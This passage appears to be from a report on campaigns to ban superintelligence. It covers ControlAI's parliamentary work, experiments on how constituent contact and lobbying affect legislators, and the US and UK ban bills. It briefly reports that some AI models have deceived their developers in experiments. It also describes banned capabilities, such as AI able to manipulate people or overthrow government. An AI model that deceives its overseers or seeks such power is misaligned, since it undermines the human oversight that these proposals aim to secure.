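| The Big Ask | Signed a motion for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed letters against net zero policies | About 50 MPs | 3 years | 17 | 0.5–2 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Joined a caucus | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 9 | 3–5 |
| Results UK | Joined all-party groups on development | More than 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 9 | 6–8 |
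| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | Signed a pledge | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | Not comparable | 1–3 |

The writers conclude that ControlAI was among the fastest and most efficient of these campaigns, though its pace looks less exceptional if only MPs are counted. About half of its 93 Westminster signatories were MPs, or roughly 35 a year. Zero Hour, a small climate group that the writers consider the closest match, also recruited about 35 MPs a year, while the People's Pledge recruited 87. ControlAI's lead over Zero Hour therefore comes from peers and members of devolved legislatures. Zero Hour may also have needed fewer staff per signature, depending on whether it had one or two people working on Parliament. The writers count from December 2024, but García Martínez dates ControlAI's first briefings to September, which would reduce its overall rate from 94 to about 75 signatories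 a year.

In ControlAI's favour, it had a harder start than the People's Pledge or Zero Hour, with an unfamiliar subject, no contacts and no famous supporters. The People's Pledge asked for something 61% of the public already wanted, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. Zero Hour started after Parliament had declared a climate emergency.

Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign asked MPs to sign a motion, which required almost nothing of them. Around 200,000 people also wrote to their MPs, and the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign's launch. The bill became law in 2008. A campaign can therefore succeed with weak commitments from politicians if it has strong public pressure behind it, but ControlAI has much less of that pressure. Politicians' support may also not last. The Conservative Environment Network's membership fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after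 the 2024 election.

### Two debates in the House of Lords

In January 2026, two signatories used short debates in the Lords to question the government about superintelligence. A minister replies on the record in such debates, but there is no vote.

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the first debate on 8 January and thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech. He asked the government to acknowledge publicly that superintelligence could cause extinction, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban, according to the transcript on the parliamentary records website Parallel Parliament (2026). Seven of the first nine speakers, including Fairfax, appear on ControlAI's list of supporters, but they did not all share his priorities. Baroness Kidron mainly warned that Britain depended too heavily on American technology companies. Baroness Bennett, who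 is not on the list, thought human-level AI was greatly hyped and worried more about power cuts and damaged data cables.

ControlAI's supporters credit it with bringing about the debates. It clearly helped, but Fairfax might have asked for a debate anyway. He told the committee that he had first spoken about the subject in his twenties and had returned to it two years earlier, before ControlAI began its briefings.

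Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, opened the second debate on 29 January by calling for an international moratorium and thanking ControlAI. The transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026) shows a more even split. Of the first six speakers, Hunt, Lord Strasburger and the Bishop of Hereford supported a moratorium. Baroness Neville-Jones thought one desirable but impossible in the short term because the Trump administration would obstruct it. Lord Tarassenko had discussed it with colleagues at the government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, and concluded that nobody could enforce it. He preferred an ethics commission, and wanted the government to consult on regulating general-purpose AI and to consider legally requiring companies to open their models to safety testing. Lord Stevenson asked the minister to confirm that the government would not suppress the development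 of superintelligence.

The government rejected the moratorium. *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) reports the minister's view that Britain could best protect itself by becoming a world leader in developing and deploying AI. Berger raised the subject again on 3 February. According to Parallel Parliament, the government whip Lord Leong replied that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030. Ministers can therefore accept that superintelligence may come soon and still refuse to seek a moratorium.

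After signing the statement, Hunt made a public call that went further than the statement did. He repeated that call in print in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*.

### Canada, the United States and Germany

ControlAI's clearest result outside Britain is a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament on AI risk and superintelligence. Miotti, the group's founder, posted a summary of its results as Andrea (2026). He lists himself and a colleague among the witnesses, along with the campaigner Connor Leahy, Malo Bourgon of MIRI, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of FLI, and the AI researcher David Krueger. A hearing gives campaigners far more time with legislators than a briefing does and puts their evidence on the public record. But most of these witnesses came from organisations that want superintelligence banned, so their testimony is weak evidence of how widely other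 experts share their view.

One ControlAI employee met about 100 Canadian lawmakers in nine months. By August 2026, more than 30 had backed the Canadian campaign. That is fewer than in Britain, but the Canadian statement is stronger because it calls for a prohibition.

In the United States, ControlAI has had more trouble reaching politicians in person. In about nine months, with the equivalent of just over one full-time employee, it met staff from more than 90 congressional offices but only 18 members of Congress. Leahy now leads this work, and Miotti says the group has shared a draft bill with offices of both parties. Americans make up about three quarters of its mailing list. By January 2026, more than 30,000 people in the US and Britain had used its tools to send over 160,000 messages to lawmakers.

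ControlAI's work in Germany is at an earlier stage. It had one employee there in March 2026 and has reported briefings but no signatures or hearings. In August it claimed to have briefed more than 400 lawmakers across all four countries.

### The dispute over talking about extinction

When ControlAI first showed its statement to MPs and their staff, they said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez considered this but kept the word. The statement has since gained more than 100 signatories, so the prediction was wrong. It is unclear whether the word helped, because a statement about security alone might have attracted more signatories, and ControlAI has not published a test of one.

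ControlAI mainly argues for honesty with politicians. García Martínez thinks a campaigner who hides the central concern cannot persuade anyone of it, and will lose trust when politicians compare notes. Miotti also sees a strategic reason for honesty, because he believes governments will accept the diplomatic and economic sacrifices of a ban only if they understand that human survival is at stake. He argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing development alone would not remove the danger. If he is right, a campaign focused only on job losses or deepfakes could win new laws and still fail to get the ban it wanted.

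Signatories' later actions are better evidence that politicians have accepted this argument than the signatures themselves, which critics can dismiss as taking little effort. Signatories have backed an emergency-shutdown amendment in the Commons, and one of them, Alex Sobel, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* notes that ControlAI drafted the bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government said a ban was not the right approach. A ban is a much stronger demand than the one in ControlAI's statement, though the lawmakers who backed it make up only about 5% of Westminster's members.

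Alarm could also backfire. Some parliamentarians told García Martínez that governments could not even remove suicide videos from the internet, so they had little hope of controlling superintelligence. Frightening these parliamentarians further may make them give up. Others may conclude that their own country must be first to have such a powerful technology. An industry lobbyist may also be able to change a politician's mind as easily as a single briefing did.

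ControlAI warns on its website that superintelligence could arrive before 2030, and Lord Fairfax told peers that they might have only five years to act. Short deadlines make the subject urgent for busy politicians, but people easily forget that these dates are only possibilities. If 2030 passes without superintelligence, politicians who repeated the warning may look foolish and be slower to listen to the next one, even if the danger has grown.

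## What experiments show about constituents' contact with legislators

Campaigns tend to meet legislators who are already inclined to agree with them. Similarly, the political scientists Broockman and Ryan found that ordinary citizens prefer to contact politicians of their own party.

When researchers instead choose at random which legislators to contact, the two groups should be alike on average in party, ideology and everything else, so any later difference comes from the contact or from chance. Chance matters a lot when the groups are small, so researchers report a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects consistent with the data. They also usually count legislators in the group they were assigned to, even if they never took the call or meeting, because those who refuse may differ from those who accept.

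### Emails, calls and polls before a vote

In a 2009 study, Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University worked with a coalition for smoke-free workplaces to test whether supporters' emails affected New Hampshire legislators' votes. The coalition's software sent the emails only to legislators in a randomly chosen group. The sample was 120 legislators, according to Magee (2020) in *Experiments in Advocacy*, while the state's House alone has 400 seats. The targeted legislators were 20 percentage points more likely to vote for the policy. They had received about three emails each, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, a review of this research on the Effective Altruism Forum.

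That is a very large effect for three emails. One reason may be that each member of the New Hampshire House represents only about 3,000 people and probably gets little mail. Chance may also have inflated the estimate. If Bergan split the 120 legislators evenly, and about 60% of them supported the policy, the true effect could be anywhere from about 3 to 37 points.

An election also did much to make New Hampshire smoke-free. The state Senate had rejected a smoke-free bill 12 to 11. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Hampshire's Smoke-Free Law*, the group's political arm then ran a direct mail campaign, and voters replaced three of the bill's opponents. The new Senate passed the bill 17 to 7.

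Bergan's second experiment, with Richard Cole, covered all 148 members of the Michigan legislature. In 2011 a coalition was campaigning for a bill requiring schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. A consulting firm phoned constituents, read them a short script about the bill and offered to connect them to their legislator immediately. The experiment assigned each legislator either no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks. *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole 2015) found that the calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

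Bergan and Cole balanced the groups by party, chamber, committee, the Republican share of the vote at the last election and earlier votes on bullying. But few legislators received no calls (only 37 if the four groups were equal in size), so the true effect could be anything from close to zero to more than 20 points. They also looked for differences between ten kinds of legislator, such as Republicans or members in their final term, and found none that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

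Extra calls to the same legislator did not help. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) suggests that a handful of calls is enough because state legislators so rarely hear from constituents. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from extra calls, but a campaign with 650 willing callers would probably do better to spread them over 30 legislators than over ten.

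In New Mexico, Butler and Nickerson tested the effect of telling legislators what their constituents thought, rather than having constituents pressure them. Before a special session in the summer of 2008, they surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals and sent half the legislators, chosen at random, the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion. A pause campaign could copy this method cheaply, but doing so would help only in districts where most people favour a pause.

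Legislators also talk to each other, so some in the control group may have learned about the polls. *Information Spillovers* (Coppock 2015) reanalysed the New Mexico votes to account for this and estimated a total effect nearly twice as large. That estimate is unsafe to use, because Coppock (2016) issued a correction after a coding error had made two of the figures wrong. The problem remains, and it would be acute for ControlAI, which asks each parliamentarian to suggest colleagues.

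### Briefings by lobbyists

A ControlAI briefing is more like expert lobbying than a call from a voter, and the evidence that expert lobbying works is weaker. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments in two state legislatures, which found no effect from any of the three lobbyists who took part.

The first experiment comes closest to what ControlAI does. In 2016 a disabled veteran who knew a southern legislature well briefed members of its lower house in person. He met 22 of the 24 members on his list and discussed four bills with each, drawn at random from 16 bills to help veterans. Members cosponsored 13.5% of the bills in the treatment group and 16.3% in the control group. After adjusting for differences in the bills' popularity, the researchers estimated his effect at −1.2 percentage points. Their standard error implies an interval from about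 −5 to +3, so he may have helped a little, but an effect as large as the one in Michigan is very unlikely.

A staff member from the legislature's veterans' caucus gave the same information to other members, and they cosponsored 26.7% of the bills. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust nonpartisan staff more than outside advocates. Their adjusted figures support this only weakly. By chance, the staffer had more of the popular bills, and adjusting for that cuts the estimated effect to 4 percentage points, with an interval from about −2 to +10.

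An earlier experiment in the same legislature provides stronger evidence for briefings by insiders. Zelizer describes it in a Niskanen Center interview, *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. He briefed about 75 legislators on behalf of a caucus, again on four bills out of 16, and cosponsorship rose by about 5 points. A pause campaign might therefore achieve more by having a sympathetic legislator's staff brief other offices than by sending its own people, though nobody has tested this on AI.

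The other three experiments took place in a northern legislature with longer sessions and more staff. A college's lobbyist twice sent legislators a one-page report on two education programmes, and a year later the president of a trade association emailed them about student aid. Each time, the researchers counted how many legislators then tweeted their support. Hardly any did, whether or not they had been lobbied, and in the last experiment none did. Legislators who received the college's report in both years were no more supportive than those who never received it.

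These three results are less informative than the first. In two of them, the control group also received an email asking for a tweet, so the researchers tested only whether the report added anything. Counting tweets also misses private help. One legislator replied that he was "on board" and was talking to the chair of the higher education committee, which may have helped the college more than a tweet.

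*Social Lobbying* (Grose, Lopez and colleagues, 2022) found that a California lobbying firm raised support on social media for an education budget item by 12 points when it took legislative staff out for a meal, but had no reliable effect when it met them in the capitol. California has only 120 legislators, so the groups were small and the estimate is imprecise. One of the researchers, Pamela Lopez, is a partner at a lobbying firm, according to the team's summary, *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*. Campaigners could not easily copy the method in Washington, because ethics rules generally stop congressional staff from accepting meals from registered lobbyists.

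Only one of these experiments directly compared a campaign's staff with constituents. Camp and colleagues report that Yan (2020) found no effect on state legislators from a phone call by an interest group's employee, but some evidence that calls from constituents persuaded them. This fits PauseAI's preference for volunteers, although a 45-minute meeting between an expert and a legislator is quite different from a phone call.

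### Who gets a meeting

Experiments suggest that constituents get access to legislators more easily than most other visitors, but less easily than donors. In two laboratory studies described by Magee, the political scientist Michelle Chin asked congressional staff to fill in a mock schedule from a set of meeting requests. The 69 staff in the first study and the 96 in the second favoured constituents, and gave no significant advantage to people from political action committees, which raise money for candidates.

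Staff in a laboratory may behave as they think they should, but Kalla and Broockman (2016) tested real decisions in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. They requested meetings with 191 congressional offices on behalf of an environmental group. The prospective attendees were all local donors, mostly small ones, but the email described them at random either as donors or only as constituents. When the email mentioned donations, senior officials were three to four times more likely to attend. PauseAI US volunteers usually meet staff, and this result suggests that some would have met someone more senior had they presented themselves as donors.

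The constituent's name also affects whether legislators reply. Butler and Broockman sent 4,859 emails to state legislators asking for help with registering to vote. Legislators answered 60.5% of those signed Jake Mueller and 55.3% of those signed DeShawn Jackson. In a similar experiment with 1,871 legislators, the response rate was 50.4% for Jacob Smith and 44.3% for Santiago Rodriguez. When a campaign compares response rates between its local groups, some of the variation may come from prejudice.

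A warm reply from a legislator is also poor evidence of support. Grose, Malhotra and colleagues sent every US senator one letter in favour of immigration and another against it. Many of the 56 who answered both described their record differently to each writer. Senators were almost twice as likely to mention something they had done for immigrants when the writer favoured immigration. In a follow-up survey, people who read a reply tailored to the opposite view were 34.5 percentage points less likely to identify the senator's real position than people who read an untailored one. Volunteers who receive an encouraging letter about AI therefore have reason to look for a vote or a public statement before they count the legislator as an ally.

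### The trial about AI

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) is a published field experiment on AI policy, in which the researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Each email contained a story, expert information or only background on the think tank, assigned at random. One story was about competition between the US and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Stories increased engagement by 34%, and expert information increased it by 28%.

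According to a summary in The Living Library, engagement meant clicking on a story or fact sheet, or signing up for or attending a webinar. The increases are relative, so if 5% of offices had engaged with the plain email, a 34% increase would bring the figure to 6.7%. The researchers did not measure votes or public positions, so the experiment shows only how to get a legislator's attention. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) adds that legislators of both parties were as interested in ethical harms as in economic competitiveness. This should encourage campaigners who believe they must talk about competition to get a hearing.

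No published experiment appears to have randomised contact about AI and then recorded what legislators did in public. The table lists the AI trial alongside the others. Intervals described as rough are estimated from the sample size.

| Experiment | Sample | Contact | Outcome | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire emails | 120 legislators | About three emails from constituents | Votes on smoke-free workplaces | +20 points | Rough: +3 to +37 |
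| Michigan calls | 148 legislators | 22, 33 or 65 calls from constituents | Vote on anti-bullying bill | +12 points | Rough: near zero to over +20 |
| New Mexico polls | Half of legislature treated | Opinion in own district | Votes on spending | Closer to local opinion | Excludes zero |
| Southern state, advocate | 81 legislators | Briefing in person | Cosponsorship | −1.2 points | −5 to +3 |
| Southern state, caucus staffer | Same 81 legislators | Briefing in person | Cosponsorship | +4 points | −2 to +10 |
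| Northern state, 2016 | 210 legislators | Research report by email | Supportive tweet | −1.4 points | −4 to +1 |
| Northern state, 2017 | 206 legislators | Research report by email and post | Supportive tweet | −0.9 points | −4 to +2 |
| Northern state, 2018 | 196 legislators | Email from trade association | Supportive tweet | No tweets in either group | Rough: up to +3 |
| California meals | At most 120 legislators | Lobbying over a meal | Support on social media | +12 points | Wide |
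| Congress, donors | 191 offices | Request mentions donations | Senior official attends | 3 to 4 times as often | Excludes zero |
| AI emails | Over 7,300 state offices | Story or expert information | Clicks and webinar sign-ups | 34% or 28% more | Relative to plain email |

### What congressional staff say influences them

The Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, has asked staff how much different kinds of contact would influence an undecided member. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, staff in the foundation's 2011 survey ranked constituents' visits above their individual letters and emails, lobbyists below both, and form letters last. Public Citizen's *Personalized emails are key to boosting grassroots influence* cites a staff survey in which 88% said personalised emails influenced their member, although only 19% chose "a lot".

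These answers favour constituents much more than the experiments alone justify. Staff have a reason to say that voters matter more than lobbyists. The question also sets a low bar, since a visit can have "some influence" without changing what the member does. Staff cannot observe what would have happened without the visit. If a member meets a worried parent and then votes for a child safety bill, an aide may honestly credit the parent, even if the member would have voted for it anyway.

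Lobbyists told the review's writer that politicians pay more attention to lobbyists than to constituents. Lobbyists have an interest in saying so, and some may have heard it from politicians who wanted to please them. *Talking to Congress*, a project by participants in AI Safety Camp, relied partly on ten discussions with people who knew the subject to determine whether contacting Congress is worthwhile. Interviews like these are good for learning how an office handles a letter, but they have the same weakness as the surveys for measuring influence.

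Staff could still be right that visits are the most influential form of contact. Kalla and Broockman arranged meetings between constituents and congressional offices, but they measured who attended, not whether the meetings changed any positions. No other experiment in the table sent constituents to meet their own legislator, so there is almost no experimental evidence on how much visits influence legislators. Experiments also miss slow effects. An aide who hears about extinction risk in April might suggest a question for a hearing in October, but a researcher who counted cosponsors in June would record no effect.

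Staff accounts and experimental results match most closely on mass email. Sending ten thousand emails now costs a group about as much as sending a hundred, so a large volume of email is no longer evidence of much effort. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, which draws on a survey of state legislators, reports that the number of messages made no difference on issues with high public attention and counted against the sender on issues with low attention. This is consistent with the Michigan experiment, in which 65 calls worked no better than 22.

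### How well staff know their constituents

Contact could change votes by correcting legislators' mistaken beliefs about what their constituents want. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2019) asked about a hundred senior congressional staff to estimate support in their own district or state for policies such as background checks on gun buyers and limits on carbon emissions. Many estimates were far from the polling results. Staff tended to guess closer to their own opinions, and those with more contact with business groups were less accurate. The sample was small and most of those invited did not reply, but the finding helps explain why New Mexico's legislators changed their votes when they saw local polls.

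If an aide believes that nobody in the district cares about superintelligence, ten calls give the aide new information. The first aide the Pittsburgh coalition met had heard a similar view of the district from the member. On this account, contact should work best where constituents already agree with the campaign and the office has not noticed. Where most of them disagree or have no opinion, a few committed volunteers could give the office a false picture of the district. People's preference for contacting legislators of their own party makes such errors more likely, since Democratic and Republican offices in the same area may hear from different people.

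Legislators do not always use information about their constituents' opinions. Kalla and Porter (2021), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, offered 2,346 legislators an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions. Only 11% opened it, and those who did were no better at judging local opinion afterwards. New Mexico's legislators did use the figures they received, perhaps because the figures concerned proposals they were about to vote on. A pause campaign that wants to share a district poll should probably wait until a relevant vote is approaching.

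### From a state bill to a pause in Congress

It is harder for constituents to be heard in Congress than in a state legislature. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, each member of Congress received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013 and may now receive about 3,000, so three emails would go unnoticed. The review scales up the results from New Hampshire and Michigan, using smaller effects to be cautious, and estimates that changing the result of one vote takes about 17,000 messages in Michigan and 2.2 million in Congress (plausible range 810,000 to 17 million).

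On that estimate, the 160,000 messages that ControlAI's supporters had sent by January 2026 would have had about a 7% chance of changing one vote in Congress if all of them had gone to Congress about the same bill, but many went to British politicians. PauseAI US's 5,000 calls and emails would have had a chance of about 0.2%. These figures are very uncertain because the model rests on two bills and assumes that each extra message adds as much as the last, which is not what happened in Michigan. A campaign needs far fewer messages than the model implies if a few calls to each office are enough, but it may need more if congressional offices ignore small numbers of messages.

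The kind of request also matters. Legislators in New Hampshire and Michigan were about to vote on a particular bill, and the callers in Michigan asked for a yes vote. Pause campaigns often make less specific requests, such as support for a treaty that nobody is negotiating. When the review appeared, ControlAI's form letter expressed concern about extinction but named no legislation. An aide can log such a letter, but it has no decision to affect. The bills of September 2026 give campaigners something closer to what the experiments tested.

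Campaigners can also help to write bills, which none of these experiments tested. Camp and colleagues note that the lobbying in their experiment began when the bills were largely finished, and that it may work better earlier, when a few legislators settle the text. ControlAI drafted the British bill and has shared a draft in Washington. If drafting turns out to be its main influence, the disappointing results for briefings may not matter much.

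Media attention and party positions are the most serious obstacles to applying the Michigan result to AI. The media had paid little attention to the anti-bullying bill and the parties had no firm positions on it, and Bergan expects smaller effects on well-publicised, polarised subjects. AI policy looked more like the Michigan bill a few years ago than it does now. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2025), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, write that early American AI policymaking appeared bipartisan, and examine what can turn such an issue partisan. A president who makes the word "AI" a test of loyalty could well do so. Once a party has taken a side, a legislator runs a real risk by breaking with it to satisfy 22 callers.

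A pause would also cost far more than an anti-bullying policy, and the companies that stood to lose would lobby against it. No experiment in the table involved opposition on that scale. The effects in Michigan and New Hampshire are therefore best read as an upper limit on how much a similar number of contacts could increase support in Congress for a pause.

Campaigns also have to persuade people to contact legislators, and frightening messages can backfire. Levine and Kline emailed 101,451 people about climate change. Magee reports that people who read a paragraph about the threat to their own health or food became more concerned, but were 13% to 15% less likely to sign a petition. The researchers think the threat made people feel short of time and money. Messages about extinction may work differently, but campaigners should measure what people do after reading them, as well as how worried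 they are. Personal attention is more promising. Hahrie Han found that 3.7% of a health group's members signed a pledge after a standard email, compared with 11% after one that quoted their own earlier words.

There is less evidence from Britain. Researchers who worked with People's Vote, which opposed Brexit, tested how well mass emails persuaded its supporters to lobby politicians, according to an LSE article. They studied the supporters' behaviour, not whether MPs changed their minds. Results from American state legislatures may not apply to MPs, who vote with their party far more reliably, or to peers, who have no constituents.

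### A trial that would test the campaigns' claims

A campaign could test its methods by introducing in several state legislatures the same resolution asking the federal government to negotiate a treaty on frontier AI. Researchers would randomly assign legislators, within each chamber and party, to receive either ten calls from constituents or none until the trial ended. They would count how many in each group cosponsored the resolution within 90 days. ControlAI's online tool already helps supporters write to their own legislators, so it could limit its prompts to the districts of legislators assigned to receive calls, much as the software did in New Hampshire.

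The number of legislators needed depends on the effect the researchers want to be able to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

legislators, where p₁ is the share who would cosponsor without any calls and p₂ the share who would do so with them. Cosponsorship of about 10% is a reasonable starting point, since that was close to the average for veterans' bills in the southern legislature. An increase to 15%, which is about what Zelizer achieved, would require 683 legislators in each group, or 1,366 in all. The average state legislature has about 148 members, so the campaign would need around ten of them, and nearly 7,000 calls. For an increase of 12 points, as in Michigan, 286 legislators would be enough.

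Congress is too small for the more cautious version. With all 535 voting members, researchers could reliably detect an increase in cosponsorship from 10% to about 18%, but would probably miss anything smaller. A pause bill is also likely to start with far fewer than 10% of members as cosponsors.

Meetings are harder to test than calls because offices can decline them. If only half the offices accepted, a 5-point effect on those that did would average 2.5 points across the whole group, and the trial would need about 2,500 legislators in each of its two groups, or two thirds of all state legislators in the United States in total. Researchers could save effort by first asking every office for a meeting and then randomising only among those that agreed, although the result would apply only to offices willing to meet.

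A larger trial could also address the disagreement between PauseAI and ControlAI over what holds legislators back. Some legislators would receive calls, some an expert briefing, some both and some neither. If da Rui and Fournes are right, a briefing should achieve much more when voters have also called. Detecting this interaction takes at least four times as many legislators as detecting the effect of calls alone, so the trial would require most of the country's state legislatures.

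Campaigns may not want to leave half the legislators uncontacted when a vote is close. They could exclude committee chairs and party leaders from the trial, as Camp and colleagues did, and contact them in the usual way. Most campaigns have too few volunteers to reach everyone anyway, so they would lose little by choosing at random which of the others to contact. Someone outside the campaign should publish the trial plan in advance and analyse the results, because a group that raises money on the strength of its influence has an incentive to find evidence of it.

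ControlAI could test the narrower question of whether its briefings lead more parliamentarians to sign the statement with far fewer people. Among parliamentarians who had agreed to a briefing, it could ask a randomly chosen half to sign before the briefing and the rest to sign after it. If 25% signed on the text alone and 48.5% signed after a briefing (the group's reported conversion rate), 63 people in each half would be enough to detect the difference. The total of 126 is fewer than the 140 first briefings ControlAI had already held in Britain by February 2026.

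## The bills to ban superintelligence or pause advanced AI

In September 2026, campaigners in Washington and London each got a bill they could ask legislators to support. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. In the House of Commons, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. Both bills would ban superintelligence at home and commit each government to seeking a ban abroad, but neither is likely to pass soon.

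### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

News reports disagree about when the American bill was introduced. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* gives the date as 3 September, but a press release from Sanders' office that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called the legislation "forthcoming". The sponsors released the full text on 23 September. It still had no bill number then, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

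Sanders and Casar are the only sponsors named in the announcements. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who was not speaking for his employer.

The permanent ban applies to AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", according to the press release of 23 September, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. It also applies to AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. The Los Angeles Times adds that a system of this second kind must be able to plan and carry out the destruction, which would seem to exclude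 a tool that only helps a person do it.

Some of those tools would fall under another part of the bill, which bans AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. This ban could affect companies sooner than the ban on superintelligence. Some models have already deceived their developers in experiments, so on a strict reading the bill could outlaw systems far less capable than a superintelligence.

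The pause would stop development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it. Casar says the pause would not apply to all AI, but the sponsors' summaries do not define "advanced".

They do not set an end date either. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010, and the new department would also have to write its rules, so the pause would probably last well over a year. A president could shorten the pause by having the department issue weak rules quickly, or prolong it by delaying the rules.

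Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk says means forced dissolution and loss of their charters. Most large American companies are chartered by a state, often Delaware, so a federal law cancelling those charters would be unusual.

The international clause would make it US policy to seek agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies and use measures such as export controls. The AI department would work on this with the State Department. Congress cannot make a president conclude a treaty, so the clause would depend on a willing White House. The domestic ban would not depend on other countries' actions. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

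### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

Sobel's bill relies less on a comparison with human intelligence. ControlAI's published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A highly intelligent system that could not do this to any of them would remain legal.

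Most of the draft concerns "precursors", which are the resources, skills and research that could lead to such a system. The government would have to list computing power as a precursor resource, and large suppliers of it would keep a register of their customers. The draft contains no compute threshold. It names four skills that are dangerous for AI systems to have without meaningful human control: hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other high-risk technologies.

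Deliberately making a material improvement in one of these skills would be the same offence as trying to build superintelligence, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. A security firm that trained an AI agent to find weaknesses in its clients' networks might therefore be breaking the law, because the same agent could break into other networks. Good intentions would be no defence. If a company improved such a skill by accident, a court would presume there had been a substantial risk, and the outcome would depend largely on whether the company had taken reasonable precautions.

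The draft also bans automated AI research, such as leaving an AI system to decide how to build its successor. The maximum sentence is again life in prison. Companies could still use AI to write code or suggest experiments if a person approved the goals and methods before each important stage.

A company convicted of developing superintelligence would pay up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would order the model destroyed. Inspectors could test a company's models without letting the company watch. Even if a company had broken no law, ministers could order it to stop an activity for up to six months and could renew the order.

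These powers would apply only if a substantial part of the work took place in Britain. A company that designed a model in London and trained it in an American data centre would probably still be covered, but one that did everything in California would not.

The draft therefore requires the government to seek a worldwide ban and to convene a ministerial meeting on the subject every six months. This duty falls on the home secretary, although the Foreign Office normally leads on treaties. The draft also has some errors, such as a wrong subsection reference in the provision on fines for ignoring safety precautions. A government that adopted the bill would probably rewrite much of it.

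### Why the British bill will probably fail, and what it can achieve

A private member's bill comes from an MP or peer who is not a minister. The Commons usually gives these bills only 13 Fridays in a session, and the 20 MPs who win a ballot have priority. Sobel used a different route, the Ten Minute Rule, as the UK Parliament (2026) agenda for 8 September shows. The rule lets an MP make a short speech asking permission to introduce a bill, but does not guarantee time to debate it. If the bill comes up without debate at the end of a Friday, a single MP can block it by shouting "object".

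An earlier private member's bill on AI made little progress. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists only a first reading, a formality without debate, in March 2025. But such bills can succeed when the government helps. The Abortion Act 1967 began as one and passed after ministers gave it extra time.

The current government opposes Sobel's bill but is "exploring" narrower action on risks to national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). The bill may have helped prompt this response, although ministers were already under pressure to act. In December 2025, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) noted that Labour's promised AI bill was more than a year overdue.

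Sobel concedes in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that the bill may not produce an international agreement on its own, but he expects it to make the government confront the threat. He also wants AI safety on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Even if the bill fails, other legislators can reuse its text.

His earlier "kill switch" amendment had a better chance of becoming law because it was attached to a government bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment would let ministers order British data centres to shut down in an AI emergency, as a last resort. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* reports support from more than ten MPs from several parties. Sobel later urged the House of Lords to take up the proposal. Ministers could accept it without agreeing to stop AI development, but it would not let them shut down a dangerous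 system running in another country.

### Would an existing model count as superintelligence?

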